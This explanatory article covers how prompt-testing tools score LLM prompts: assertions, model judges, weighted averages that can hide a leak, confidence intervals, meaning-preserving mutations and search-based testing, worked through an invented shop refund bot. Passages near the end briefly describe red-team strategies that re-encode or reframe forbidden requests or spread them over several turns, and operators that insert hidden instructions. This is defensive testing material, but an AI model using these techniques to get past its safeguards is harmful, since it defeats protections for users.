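# How prompt-testing tools measure the robustness of LLM prompts, and where their scores mislead

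## What is being tested when someone tests a prompt?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and continues it. Developers steer it with a prompt, which is text the model receives before or along with the user's input. Prompt-testing tools run a prompt on many inputs, often on several models and in several wordings, then grade the outputs automatically and report a score. Developers use the score to choose between prompts or models, and some tools can also stop a change from going live if the score is too low.

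Much of this testing concerns the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user input. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes it as the component that sets the tone, style and behavioural limits of the model's replies. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) compares a prompt to a function in a program, since it takes an input, returns an output and does a particular job. It also notes that, unlike code, the same prompt can give different outputs on successive runs, and its behaviour depends on the model that interprets it.

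### A support prompt for an online shop

An invented system prompt will serve as the example throughout. It belongs to an online shop that uses an LLM to answer customers:

> You answer customers of an online shop. Offer a refund only if the order arrived within the last 30 days; otherwise decline. Reply with a JSON object with two fields: "decision", either "refund" or "decline", and "message", the text for the customer. Never reveal account data, such as an address or card number, in the message.

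The prompt contains a refund rule, a format rule and an account-data rule. The format rule requires JSON, a plain-text format with named fields, so that the shop's other software can read the decision and act on it. When a customer writes in, the shop's software looks up the order and adds its record to the model's input, including the delivery date, the address and the card number. This gives the model the information it needs to apply the refund rule, but also makes it possible for the model to break the account-data rule.

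A test case is one input and the checks that its output must pass. For example, a customer writes that a kettle leaks and asks for the money back, and the order record shows delivery 12 days ago. The output must be valid JSON, its decision must be "refund", and its message must contain no account data. A second test case could keep the customer's message but change the delivery date to 45 days ago, so that the correct decision becomes "decline".

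Each automatic check is an assertion. A few lines of code can check whether the output is valid JSON and whether the decision field holds the right word. The account-data rule is harder to check, because code can search for the card number as a string of digits but will miss a message that spells the digits out in words. IMDA notes that rule-based graders miss content in alternate spellings or paraphrase. Developers therefore often give such checks to a model judge, a second language model that reads the output and grades it. A model judge handles paraphrase better, but it can grade the same output differently each time.

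In software testing, an oracle is the code, model judge or person that decides whether an output is right or wrong. The source of the oracle's standard matters a good deal. PromptPex, built by Sharma and colleagues, uses a model to extract rules from the prompt and then checks whether outputs comply with the prompt. Sharma and colleagues distinguish this compliance from correctness. Suppose the shop's real policy allows refunds for 14 days, but the developer typed 30 by mistake. A refund on day 20 complies with the prompt but breaks the policy. An oracle that takes its rules from the prompt will pass that refund every time. Only someone who knows the policy, or a test case written by such a person, can catch the error.

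### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

An LLM produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it samples one, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.9 and "decline" a probability of 0.1 in the kettle case, about one run in ten will reject a valid claim, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

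Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always chooses the most probable token, which in theory makes the output the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Thinking Machines, reports that the output of commercial LLM services often still varies, and attributes this to changing server load in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A provider processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the arithmetic rounds. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable they can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output then follows from that token. Morph (2026), a vendor of code-editing models, reports in an article with the same main title that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs.

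This complicates any comparison of two prompts. Suppose the support prompt and a reworded version both have a 0.9 chance of a correct decision. If each is run once, the chance that one passes and the other fails is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so nearly one comparison in five will show a difference that the rewording did not cause. IMDA therefore separates consistency, meaning stable results over repeated runs, from robustness, meaning dependable behaviour when the inputs vary. Without measuring consistency, a tester cannot tell how much of an apparent lack of robustness is due to sampling.

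Differences between models are often larger and more systematic. Sharma and colleagues tested a prompt that asks for the grammatical category of a word and says "Return only the part of speech tag." One model, gpt-oss, mostly returned the bare tag, while an older one, gpt-3.5, often put "Output:" in front of it. Even gpt-oss sometimes added its reasoning. They trace this to an ambiguity in the instruction, which can be read as ruling out the full name of the category ("noun" instead of "NN") but not an explanation. The support prompt can fail in a similar way. A model that introduces its JSON with a friendly sentence may get every refund decision right and still fail every test case, because the shop's software cannot read the reply.

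Developers can't avoid the problem by staying with one model either, because providers withdraw old ones. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that GPT-5 would shut down for developers on December 11, and named a replacement. It advises developers to send representative requests to both models and compare the outputs before switching. This amounts to rerunning the test suite (the whole collection of test cases) with the same prompt on a different model.

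### Two practices that share the name "mutation"

Many prompt-testing tools alter something and observe the effect. They call the alteration a mutation and each altered version a mutant. "Mutation" covers two practices, and a result that is good in one is bad in the other.

Suppose a developer rewrites the refund rule as "Only orders that arrived in the last 30 days qualify for a refund." The rewording doesn't change which orders should qualify, so every decision should stay the same. If a decision flips, and keeps flipping over repeated runs, something in the system is sensitive to wording that should not matter. This kind of rewording is a meaning-preserving mutation. Testing with it is a form of metamorphic testing, which software testers use when they do not know a program's correct output in advance. The tester instead states a relation that must hold between two outputs, which here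 is that the decisions agree.

Consistency can be measured without anyone writing down the right answers. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica et al., 2025) defines one such measure for classification tasks, called "sensitivity", which tracks how predictions change across rephrasings of a prompt. But consistent answers can still be wrong. A support bot that declines every refund request under every wording of its prompt has zero sensitivity, even if some of those refunds were due.

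Serbout (2025), in *Quirx*, describes a customer-service bot, similar to the shop's, that responds differently to "How do I cancel my subscription?" and "Cancel my subscription how?" Here the customer's wording varies, rather than the developer's as in the refund example. Serbout's tool, also called Quirx, is meant to test both kinds of variation, but they differ in practical importance. The shop controls its system prompt and can leave a working sentence alone, so sensitivity there is mostly a hazard for whoever edits the prompt next. The shop cannot control how customers write, so sensitivity to their wording will produce wrong decisions from the first day.

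Now suppose the developer deliberately makes the prompt worse by deleting the account-data rule, then reruns the tests. This is a degrading mutation, and it evaluates the test suite, since at least one test should fail. Programmers have long done the same with ordinary code, which they call mutation testing. They introduce small faults into a program and count how many the tests detect. muteval, an open-source tool, applies the method to prompts. In its sample run, a prompt instructs the model to admit when the supplied documents do not contain an answer. The test suite checks the answers but has no test for that instruction, so it still passes after muteval deletes or inverts the instruction.

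A surviving mutant, one that passes all the tests, is not always a sign of weak tests, however. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) measured the share of altered versions of working programs that still passed their tests, and treated it as a property of the software, its tolerance of change. The share averaged 26.7%, 29.8% and 43.7% in three groups of programs whose test suites differed greatly in quality. With a deliberately weak test for a small sorting program, which required only that the program compile and run without crashing, the share reached 84.8%. Weak tests can evidently raise the share, but they do not account for all of it.

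The same ambiguity applies to the deleted account-data rule. Perhaps no assertion checks for leaked addresses, or perhaps the assertions are fine and the model withholds addresses without being told to. muteval tries to separate these cases by checking whether the output changed at all. It also generates some paraphrases and reorderings, and it reports their results but leaves them out of its score because a good test suite should let a harmless rewording pass.

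The tools' names do not make clear what is being tested. *MutEval* (2026) presents a framework for measuring how well code-writing models withstand altered prompts and code, while muteval, whose name differs only in capitalization, evaluates the quality of tests.

### Model, prompt, application or test suite

The result of a single test depends on the model, the prompt, the software around them and the oracle. A tester can learn about one of these from a score only by varying that one while holding the others fixed, or at least knowing what else has changed.

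| What the score is about | What the tester varies | What the tester holds fixed | A question about the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model | Prompt, test cases, assertions | Which model keeps to the JSON format? |
| The prompt | The prompt's content or wording | Model, test cases, assertions | Does the new refund rule give better decisions? |
| The application | Inputs to the finished product | The whole product, with its filters and databases | Can a customer get a card number out of the live bot? |
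| The test suite | Deliberate faults in the prompt | Test cases and assertions | Would a test fail if the account-data rule vanished? |

In practice, the rows overlap. Serbout presents Quirx as a measure of prompt robustness and also uses it to choose between models. On a scale where 1 means that no rewording made a difference, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.23 on a summarisation prompt and two Claude models scored 0.58. All four models in the comparison scored 1.00 on a sentiment classification prompt. Serbout concludes that robustness depends on both the task and the provider. That is plausible, but the published examples contain only one prompt for each task, so the gap between summarisation and classification might come from those particular prompts. The order of the models could also have been different on a second summarisation prompt.

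The distinction between model and application matters most for safety. Promptfoo, a company that makes a widely used testing tool, points out in its guidance on model security that successful attacks on a model do not show that a deployed product is insecure. The shop might run a separate program, called an output filter, that removes card numbers from every message before the customer sees it. The model and prompt could then regularly fail the account-data rule while the application passes. Conversely, if the shop's software retrieves the wrong order, the application can fail even with a sound prompt and a good model, because the model will apply the 30-day rule to the wrong date.

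IMDA recommends testing at both levels. Output testing grades the application's output without examining its parts. Component testing involves running one part alone, or removing a part and seeing how the results change. IMDA recommends component testing even when the outputs look fine, because an application may answer correctly even though its search step fetched irrelevant documents. For the shop, switching off the filter in a test environment would show how much of the bot's discretion comes from the prompt and how much from the filter.

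### Where the main tools fit

Promptfoo is a general-purpose tool. A developer lists prompts, models, test cases and assertions in a configuration file, and the tool runs the combinations, displays the outputs in a grid called a test matrix, and computes pass rates from it. It also does red teaming, sending adversarial inputs to a system to provoke unsafe or forbidden behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Red teaming* documentation, ordinary evaluations measure whether a system behaves as intended, while red teaming probes what it does under hostile or unexpected inputs. Promptfoo can therefore produce both a quality score for the shop's prompt and a security score for its application. Quirx is narrower and measures how far outputs drift under meaning-preserving mutations, while muteval audits test suites, including those already written for Promptfoo.

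On March 9, 2026, OpenAI announced in *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo* that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents in businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the parties did not disclose the terms. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 were active each month.

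According to both announcements, the purchase was subject to customary closing conditions. It has almost certainly closed since, as a March 16 notice in the project's code repository says Promptfoo "has joined OpenAI", and later wording describes it as "now part of OpenAI". Neither company seems to have published a closing date.

A developer who uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's is now relying on software that OpenAI owns. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting other companies' models. The tool also remains open source, so outsiders can inspect how it computes a score.

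OpenAI had its own evaluation product, Evals, on its developer platform. On June 3, 2026, it told users in *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* that it was winding Evals down and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI scheduled existing evaluations to become read-only on October 31 and set November 30 as the final date.

Both products build tests from the same parts (test data, prompts, models and scoring criteria), so a team can rebuild its tests by hand. But OpenAI warns that similarity-based scores may differ in the new system, and that users should validate any rebuilt grader, especially a model judge, before relying on it. If the shop moved its test suite across and the pass rate fell from 95% to 90%, the prompt and the model might still be as good as before.

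## How does a test matrix turn outputs into a pass rate?

A pass rate is the share of outputs that pass their checks (assertions). To calculate it, a tool fills in a prompt template, calls a model, applies the assertions, combines their results into a pass or fail result for each test case, and counts the passes. Each step has settings, which developers often leave at their defaults, and changing a setting can change the pass rate even when the prompt and the model stay the same.

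### One run, from template to count

The shop's developer writes the prompt as a template with gaps for the customer's message and the order record, and each test case fills those gaps. According to Promptfoo's *Reference*, the tool runs every test case with every prompt and model in the configuration. The leaking-kettle case therefore runs with each version of the support prompt on each model, and each combination fills one cell of the test matrix.

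A script can tidy the model's output before the assertions run, for example by removing a greeting in front of the JSON. The shop's live software must then do the same tidying, or the tests will pass replies that the software cannot read. After the assertions run, the tool records a pass or fail for the cell, a score usually between 0 and 1, and the response time.

Two versions of the support prompt, three models and 50 cases give 2 × 3 × 50 = 300 outputs. Running each combination five times to measure consistency gives 1,500. If the developer then adds ten mutants of each prompt, there are 22 prompts and 22 × 3 × 50 × 5 = 16,500 outputs. An assertion that uses a model judge adds at least one more model call per output.

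By default, Promptfoo runs each case once and caches outputs on disk, so a rerun may return stored text instead of a fresh sample. To see random variation, a tester needs to repeat each case with the cache off, as the example configuration in Promptfoo's documentation does with three repeats.

A single pass rate for the whole grid can mislead. The 300 outputs form six columns of 50, one for each pairing of a prompt with a model. If five columns pass 48 cases each and the sixth passes 30, the overall rate is 270 out of 300, or 90%, even though the sixth pairing fails 40% of its cases. The rate for each column is usually more useful.

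A tester who repeats a case must also decide what counts as passing it. By default, lm-evaluation-harness, a program researchers use to run benchmarks, keeps only the first repeat's score, according to its *scoring and metrics* documentation. It can also average the repeats, or estimate the chance that at least one of several attempts passes. Suppose the bot handles a case correctly in 90% of runs. The average is then 0.9, the chance that at least one of five runs passes is 99.999%, and the chance that all five pass is 59%. "At least one" suits a programmer who can generate five solutions and keep the one that works, but not a shop whose customer gets only one reply.

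### Checks by code and checks by a model

Promptfoo's *Deterministic metrics* lists several dozen checks that need no judge. The simplest test whether the output equals or contains a given string. The prefix "not-" reverses a check, so a developer can require that the output not contain the customer's card number. Other checks test properties of the call, such as whether it stayed within a cost limit, which works only if the model's provider reports the cost.

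The shop's developer needs the `is-json` check, which requires the whole output to be valid JSON. The `contains-json` check accepts valid JSON anywhere in the output, so it passes the reply with a friendly opening, which the shop's software cannot read. Both checks can also compare the JSON with a schema, a formal description of the required fields. Exact matching suits the decision field, which has two allowed values, but not the message, which can take many acceptable forms.

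For the message, the developer can write a criterion in ordinary language, such as "The message reveals no account data." According to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, the tool sends the criterion and the output to a model judge and asks for a JSON object with a reason, a score from 0 to 1 and a pass field that is true or false. Unless the developer sets a threshold, the pass field alone determines whether the output passes, so an output with a score of 0 passes if the judge also wrote "true". If the judge leaves out the pass field, any score above zero passes, so a rubric that awards partial credit can let through an output that scored 0.1. With a threshold, an output passes only if its score reaches the threshold and the pass field is not false.

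The judge can change without anyone deciding to change it. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* says the tool picks a default judge based on which providers' credentials it finds, so two developers can run the same configuration file with different judges. One common way of setting the model under test for a whole suite also makes that model the judge, unless the developer names another, so it grades its own replies. Judges make mistakes, which a later section measures, but the arithmetic below assumes that every assertion gives the right result.

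### How one serious failure can vanish in an average

A case with several assertions needs a rule for combining them. Promptfoo's *Assertions & metrics* gives the score of a case as a weighted average,

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where sᵢ is the score of assertion i and wᵢ its weight, 1 by default. If the developer sets no threshold for the case, every assertion with a nonzero weight must pass. If the developer does set one, the case passes when S reaches it, and the documentation warns that this "can override individual assertion verdicts". An assertion with weight 0 always passes and only records its measurement.

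Suppose each of the shop's cases has five equally weighted checks: valid JSON, the right decision, a length limit, a cost limit and no account data in the message. The bot correctly approves the kettle refund in valid JSON, within the length and cost limits, but its message includes the customer's home address. Four checks pass and one fails, so S = 4/5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.75, the case passes. If the bot did this in all 50 cases, the pass rate would be 100%.

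Giving the account-data check a heavier weight helps only until the developer adds enough other checks. With a weight of 2 on that check, the leaking reply scores 4/6 = 0.67 and fails. If the developer later adds four harmless checks on tone and spelling, the same reply scores 8/10 = 0.8 and passes again, because the unchanged account-data check is now a smaller share of the total weight.

The safer rule makes the account-data check pass or fail the case on its own. In Promptfoo, the developer can put the other four checks in a group that passes when three of them do, leave the account-data check outside the group, and set no threshold for the case as a whole. The group and the check must then both pass. A custom scoring function can do the same job, and the documentation lists failing a case over one critical metric among its uses. The rules give different verdicts on the same two replies:

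| Reply | Average of at least 0.75 | All five checks must pass | Account-data check must pass, plus three of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the address, otherwise correct | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Reveals nothing, but runs over the length limit | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The shop would probably want to take the decision check out of the group as well, since a wrong refund is worse than a long message. Some tools build a similar distinction into their defaults. llm-expect, a small testing library, sets its threshold at 0.8 for most metrics and at 1.0 for safety, so every safety check has to pass.

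### Writing test cases, or generating them from the prompt

Developers can write test cases by hand, as in the leaking kettle example, by choosing an input and working out what the output should be. This is slow, and people tend to think of the situations they already had in mind when they wrote the prompt. PromptPex, Sharma and colleagues' tool for deriving rules from a prompt, automates the work in stages.

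A model, GPT-5 in the 2026 version, first reads the prompt and writes an input specification, which describes what a valid input looks like. It then extracts output rules, each of which must be checkable from the output alone. For the shop, one rule would be that the decision field contains either "refund" or "decline". Next, the model writes an inverse of each rule, in this case that the field contains something else. Finally, it generates inputs for the rules and the inverse rules, within the limits of the input specification. The inverse rules lead it to generate awkward but valid inputs, such as a customer asking for half the money back, which might lead the bot to write "partial refund".

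Sharma and colleagues tested PromptPex on 22 prompts and four models, against a baseline in which GPT-5 wrote tests directly from the prompt, following detailed instructions on good testing. On every model, a larger share of PromptPex's tests than of the baseline's led to outputs that broke the prompt's rules. The difference was greatest on gpt-oss, the strongest of the four models. Tests from inverse rules caused more violations than tests from the rules themselves. A model judged nearly all the tests to be valid inputs.

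These results support the method, but the measure favors it. More violations count as better tests, so a test also counts as a success when the judge wrongly reports a violation. Sharma and colleagues ran each test only once per model, and they acknowledge that the judge, o4-mini, comes from the same family as the model that wrote the tests.

The team also found that, on average, 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt. The model had invented the rest, often to fill a gap. For example, one prompt asked for the category of a news article without mentioning articles that fit two categories. To see whether the rules left anything out, the team rebuilt each prompt from its extracted rules and compared how often the two versions led to violations. Agreement averaged 96.8%, but it was measured by cosine similarity, which ignores overall size, so a rebuilt prompt that led to violations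 exactly twice as often on every model would still show perfect agreement.

Deriving tests from the prompt under test is circular. As the 14-day refund policy showed, a mistake in the prompt becomes a rule in the tests. Similarly, if a developer accidentally deletes the account-data rule and then regenerates the suite, the tests for that rule disappear too, and the new suite passes. Tests generated from an earlier version of the prompt would still catch the deletion, so the shop should save its generated tests and rerun them after each edit. PromptPex also lets developers bring in knowledge from outside the prompt by adding their own rules to the specification.

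PromptPex's judge receives the prompt and the output but not the input. It can check that "refund" is an allowed word, but not that the order arrived 45 days ago. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave it to the user to add the correct answer to each case. PromptPex also cannot generate the retrieved documents that many applications add to a prompt, so the shop would have to supply the order records itself.

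### How precise is a pass rate?

Suppose one column of the matrix passes 45 of its 50 cases. The pass rate is 90%, but another 50 cases of the same kind would probably give a different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the cases as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible cases and asks how far the observed rate p is likely to lie from the rate over the whole pool. For n independent cases, the standard error, a measure of the typical distance, is

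SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and a 95% confidence interval runs from p − 1.96 × SE to p + 1.96 × SE. Here SE = √(0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.042, so the interval runs from about 82% to 98%.

The formula breaks down on small test suites. If all 50 cases pass, then p = 1, the standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if 50 cases had proved the bot perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data where they knew the true rate. Even with 100 cases, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

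(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If a bot passes 45 of 50 tests, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from 79% to 96%. If it passes all 50, the interval runs from 93% to 100%, so a bot with a perfect score on this suite could still fail one customer in fifteen.

Comparisons between two prompts can be more precise, because both run on the same cases. Suppose the old prompt passes 45 of 50 cases, and the new one fails the same five and three more. Treating the two results as unrelated gives a difference of 6 percentage points, plus or minus 13. Miller recommends computing the standard error from the case-by-case differences, which here gives 6 points, plus or minus 7. The interval still includes zero, so the three extra failures do not establish that the new prompt is worse in general. Those failures are still worth reading, because even one leaked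 card number matters.

Six columns make 15 pairs to compare. If all six were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false difference, the developer could expect 0.75 false differences per run. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for the number of comparisons and estimates how many cases a test needs to detect a difference of a given size.

All these intervals account only for random sampling error. The shop's developer did not draw the 50 cases at random from real customers' messages. If the suite contains no angry customers or no orders with two deliveries, no formula will widen the interval to account for them.

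### Why 20 mutants of 50 cases are not 1,000 cases

If a developer has a model reword each customer's message in 20 ways, the suite grows to 1,000 inputs but still covers only 50 situations. The 20 versions of the kettle complaint share one order record and one correct decision, so if the bot misreads that record, it will probably fail most of them together. The simple formula gives 90% plus or minus 1.9 points, but that interval is probably too narrow because the formula treats the 1,000 results as independent.

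Statisticians express the loss as a design effect. If each case has m variants, and ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same case, the variance of the pass rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the simple formula assumes. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. For 50 cases with 20 variants each and a pass rate of 90%:

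| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | ± 1.9 points |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | ± 6.0 points |
| 0.744 | 15.1 | 66 | ± 7.2 points |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | ± 8.3 points |

The value 0.744 is the median correlation between repeated runs of the same problem in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each under two prompts. About 80% of the problems passed all five times or failed all five times, so the extra runs usually repeated the first result. Results should vary more across rewordings than across exact repeats. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied meaning-preserving changes to standard benchmarks and found that wording accounted for up to half of the variation in a model's results, and differences between questions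 for the rest. That puts ρ at roughly 0.5 or above. They ran each version once, so some of the variation they attribute to wording is sampling noise. At a ρ of 0.5, the 950 additional outputs are equivalent to about 45 additional cases.

The developer can correct for this by averaging the 20 results for each case, then computing the standard error from the 50 averages. Miller gives this rule for repeated answers and a more general formula for grouped questions. On a mathematics benchmark that translates each question into several languages, which is much like rewording it, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times the uncorrected one. On a reading test with many questions per passage, it was about three times as large. The correction also needs enough groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a minimum of about 50. Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected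 intervals were also unreliable on small suites, where only a Bayesian model of the groups worked well.

Pooling the runs can make an interval too narrow or too wide, depending on the question. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals from pooled runs were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems, and about twice as wide for describing performance on the same 99 problems. The interval is therefore too narrow for a shop that wants to know how the bot will perform with next month's customers. If the shop only wants to know whether an edit changed the results on its existing suite, the interval is too wide, and repeated runs do add precision.

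Results in the same column of the grid are also dependent, because all 50 cases there share one mutant's wording of the system prompt. A clumsy wording can harm many of them at once, so ten mutants are a sample of only ten wordings, no matter how many cases each one runs on.

### Estimating the full grid from a few cells

A full grid of wordings and cases is expensive, and the dependence between cells means that many of them add little. The same dependence makes it possible to predict some cells from others. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, present a method called PromptEval that runs a small part of the grid and estimates the rest. Its basic version borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners estimate pupils' abilities and questions' difficulties from the same answer sheets. Each prompt wording i gets a quality θᵢ, each case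 j gets a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a correct output is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).

A wording with quality 2 has an 88% chance of passing a case of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of passing a case of difficulty 3. To choose which cells to run, PromptEval repeatedly takes a wording with the fewest results so far and pairs it with a case that also has few. It then fits the qualities and difficulties to the results and fills in the missing cells with predicted probabilities. If a wording passed three of the four cases it ran on, and its predicted probabilities for the other 46 average 0.85, its estimated pass rate is (3 + 46 × 0.85)/50 = 84%.

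Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks for which they had complete grids of 100 or more wordings. With 200 evaluations per task, about 1% of the grid, they could estimate the median wording's score accurately. Scores near the extremes, such as the score that the worst 5% of wordings fall below, required more evaluations. This is a drawback for safety testing, because a developer worried about leaks cares most about the worst wordings. The basic model also assumes that a better wording improves every case, so it cannot represent a wording that works well in general but causes the bot to miss the rule for orders just past 30 days.

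The savings depend on the size of the grid. For one model, the shop's 22 prompts and 50 cases make 1,100 cells, so 200 evaluations would cover 18% of them, and a patient developer could run all 1,100. A company with many models and products could also use results from one model or product to predict results for another. *N²* (2025), a software package for filling in incomplete tables, does this with PromptEval's data by matching models and tasks that behave alike.

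On a fixed budget, the developer also has to choose between more cases, more wordings and more repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines this choice on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the score, so the best plan was to use every available question before adding wordings. The naive plan in the comparison was to run the same question three times with the same wording. The shop's proportions may differ, and a small pilot with a few wordings and two or three repeats would show them. If they are at all similar, an hour spent writing new cases will improve the pass rate's precision more than another thousand mutants would.

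## How do tools generate mutated prompts and keep their meaning the same?

A tool makes a mutant by applying an operator, a procedure that alters text. In robustness testing, the operator has to leave the correct behaviour unchanged, because the tool grades the mutant with the assertions written for the original. If an operator changes "the last 30 days" to "the last 90 days", the bot should decide some cases differently, so those differences are not evidence of fragility.

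### What the operators change

Lexical operators alter characters or single words. "My kettle leaks and I want my money back" might become "my kettel leaks and i want my money back", gain a double space, or have "drips" in place of "leaks". A person barely notices these changes, but a model receives text as tokens, and a misspelled word usually breaks into several rare ones. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an IBM tool with 68 operators in 11 families, and explains that they can all alter an output because they change the token sequence. Synonyms need the most care because a natural substitute can change the meaning. For example, "the past month" can be longer than "the last 30 days", since some months have 31 days.

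Paraphrase operators use a language model to reword a whole passage. The refund rule might become "Decline refund requests unless the order arrived in the last 30 days."

Structural operators keep the sentences but change their arrangement. A tool could put the shop's format rule before its refund rule, turn the rules into a bulleted list, or separate the instructions from the order record with a row of equals signs instead of a blank line. Such changes can break references between parts of a prompt. *Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that asks for the answer inside tags named ANS. If an operator renames the tags to RESULT without changing the request, the two no longer match. The paper's tool checks for such mismatches after each change and uses a model to repair them.

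The order of two JSON fields can affect a model's answer. Some software forces a model to write the fields in the order that the schema lists them, and Tran's tool has an operator that shuffles that order. The shop's software can read the fields in either order, but if "message" came before "decision", the bot would write its reply to the customer first, and the decision would then depend on what the reply said.

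The last family of mutations changes the few-shot examples, also called demonstrations, which are sample inputs and outputs in the prompt. If the shop's prompt had three, a tool could reorder them, replace one or leave one out. Reordering them doesn't change the prompt's meaning, but leaving one out may. For instance, the refund rule leaves it slightly unclear whether day 30 counts, and an example that grants a refund on exactly day 30 settles the question.

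*PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) groups these operators by the part of the prompt they change. It divides a prompt into the instruction, the format (labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:"), the demonstrations and the particular input. Formatting changes can apply to any part, while paraphrasing applies to the instruction and demonstration editing to the demonstrations. Another operator adds related but irrelevant text to the input, such as a customer's remark that the kettle was a birthday present. Three versions of each of the four parts make 81 prompts, so the tool can draw a random sample of them.

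Keeping the parts of a prompt separate lets a tester change them one at a time. When Habba and colleagues did this, editing the demonstrations changed Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy a lot on graduate-level science questions but hardly at all on other tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, changing the format had almost no effect on the science questions but a larger effect on reading comprehension. A developer therefore can't assume that the same part of a prompt will always be fragile, and has to test their own prompt on the model they plan to use.

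### Fixed rules, model rewrites and searches

Operators that follow fixed rules are the easiest to reproduce. If an operator makes random choices, such as which letters to swap, a number called a seed determines them, so the same text, settings and seed give the same mutant. Tran ran 63 rule-based operators 20 times across five seeds, and every repeat matched. MutEval, the framework for code-writing models, also generates its mutations deterministically. A study that combines operators must also record their order. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then deleting the space gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld". The rules also differ between tools, so two studies that report results for "typos" may have made different edits.

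Fixed rules cannot rephrase a sentence, so tools use a model, which makes the test harder to reproduce exactly. Repeating the request later may produce different rewrites, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by then. Some rewrites are also duplicates. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) describes a procedure that uses a model to generate ten rewrites of each query at each of five levels, from typos to rambling, and keeps five distinct ones per level. As with generated test cases, the developer should save the mutated prompts and reuse them in later runs.

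A search-based tool uses the application's earlier responses to decide what to try next. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* to test several systems, including in-car assistants that recommend places to go. Their tool, STELLAR-D, describes each request as a list of features, such as venue type, cuisine, minimum rating, tone and kind of misspelling. It draws the first batch of lists at random, and a model writes each one as a sentence, such as "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4." The tool then sends the sentences to the system being tested and scores how bad each response is.

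The tool is most likely to choose the lists that led to the worst responses as parents for the next batch. Crossing an Italian restaurant rated 4 with a German bar rated 5 can produce an Italian bar rated 5, and random changes to single features add variety. The tool also rewards requests that differ greatly from those in an archive of earlier tests, because a search for failures alone tends to keep finding the same kind. Many of these steps change what the driver wants, not just the wording, so the oracle has to judge each response against the new request.

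Guided searches found substantially more failures than random sampling in nearly all of 18 configurations, which totaled over a million tests. Searches that rewarded diversity found fewer failures, but of more types. Search is therefore a good way to find things to fix, but its failure rate is not an estimate of how often users encounter failures.

Suppose 2% of the shop's customers write hurried, misspelled messages about orders delivered close to 30 days ago. The bot gets 30% of those wrong and 1% of everything else. The failure rate for customers is

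0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.6%.

A search soon discovers the weak spot and might spend 80% of its tests there. Its failure rate is then

0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 24%,

for the same bot. A developer who knew how common each kind of message was could reweight the results, but needs a fresh random sample within each kind, because the search also favours the worst messages inside the weak spot.

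Because the search depends on the model's responses, it is also harder to reproduce, since a chance difference in one response can change which prompts it tries next. The saved tests can be rerun, but they are a poor basis for comparing models, because a search against one model collects that model's weaknesses and may miss another's.

Red teaming tools also transform prompts. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* lists ways to re-encode a forbidden request, reframe it in a more acceptable-looking context, or spread it over several turns of conversation. These test resistance to attack, which is a different property from tolerance of ordinary rewording. A bot can do well on either one and fail the other. For example, it might understand every misspelled refund request but give in to a determined attacker. Averaging the two kinds of results would therefore produce a score that describes neither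 property. Tran's catalogue keeps them separate by marking operators that insert hidden instructions as out of scope for robustness tests and reserving them for defensive testing.

### Why a filter can keep the wrong sentence

Many tools filter their mutants automatically, most often by embedding similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on related subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists a and b is the cosine similarity,

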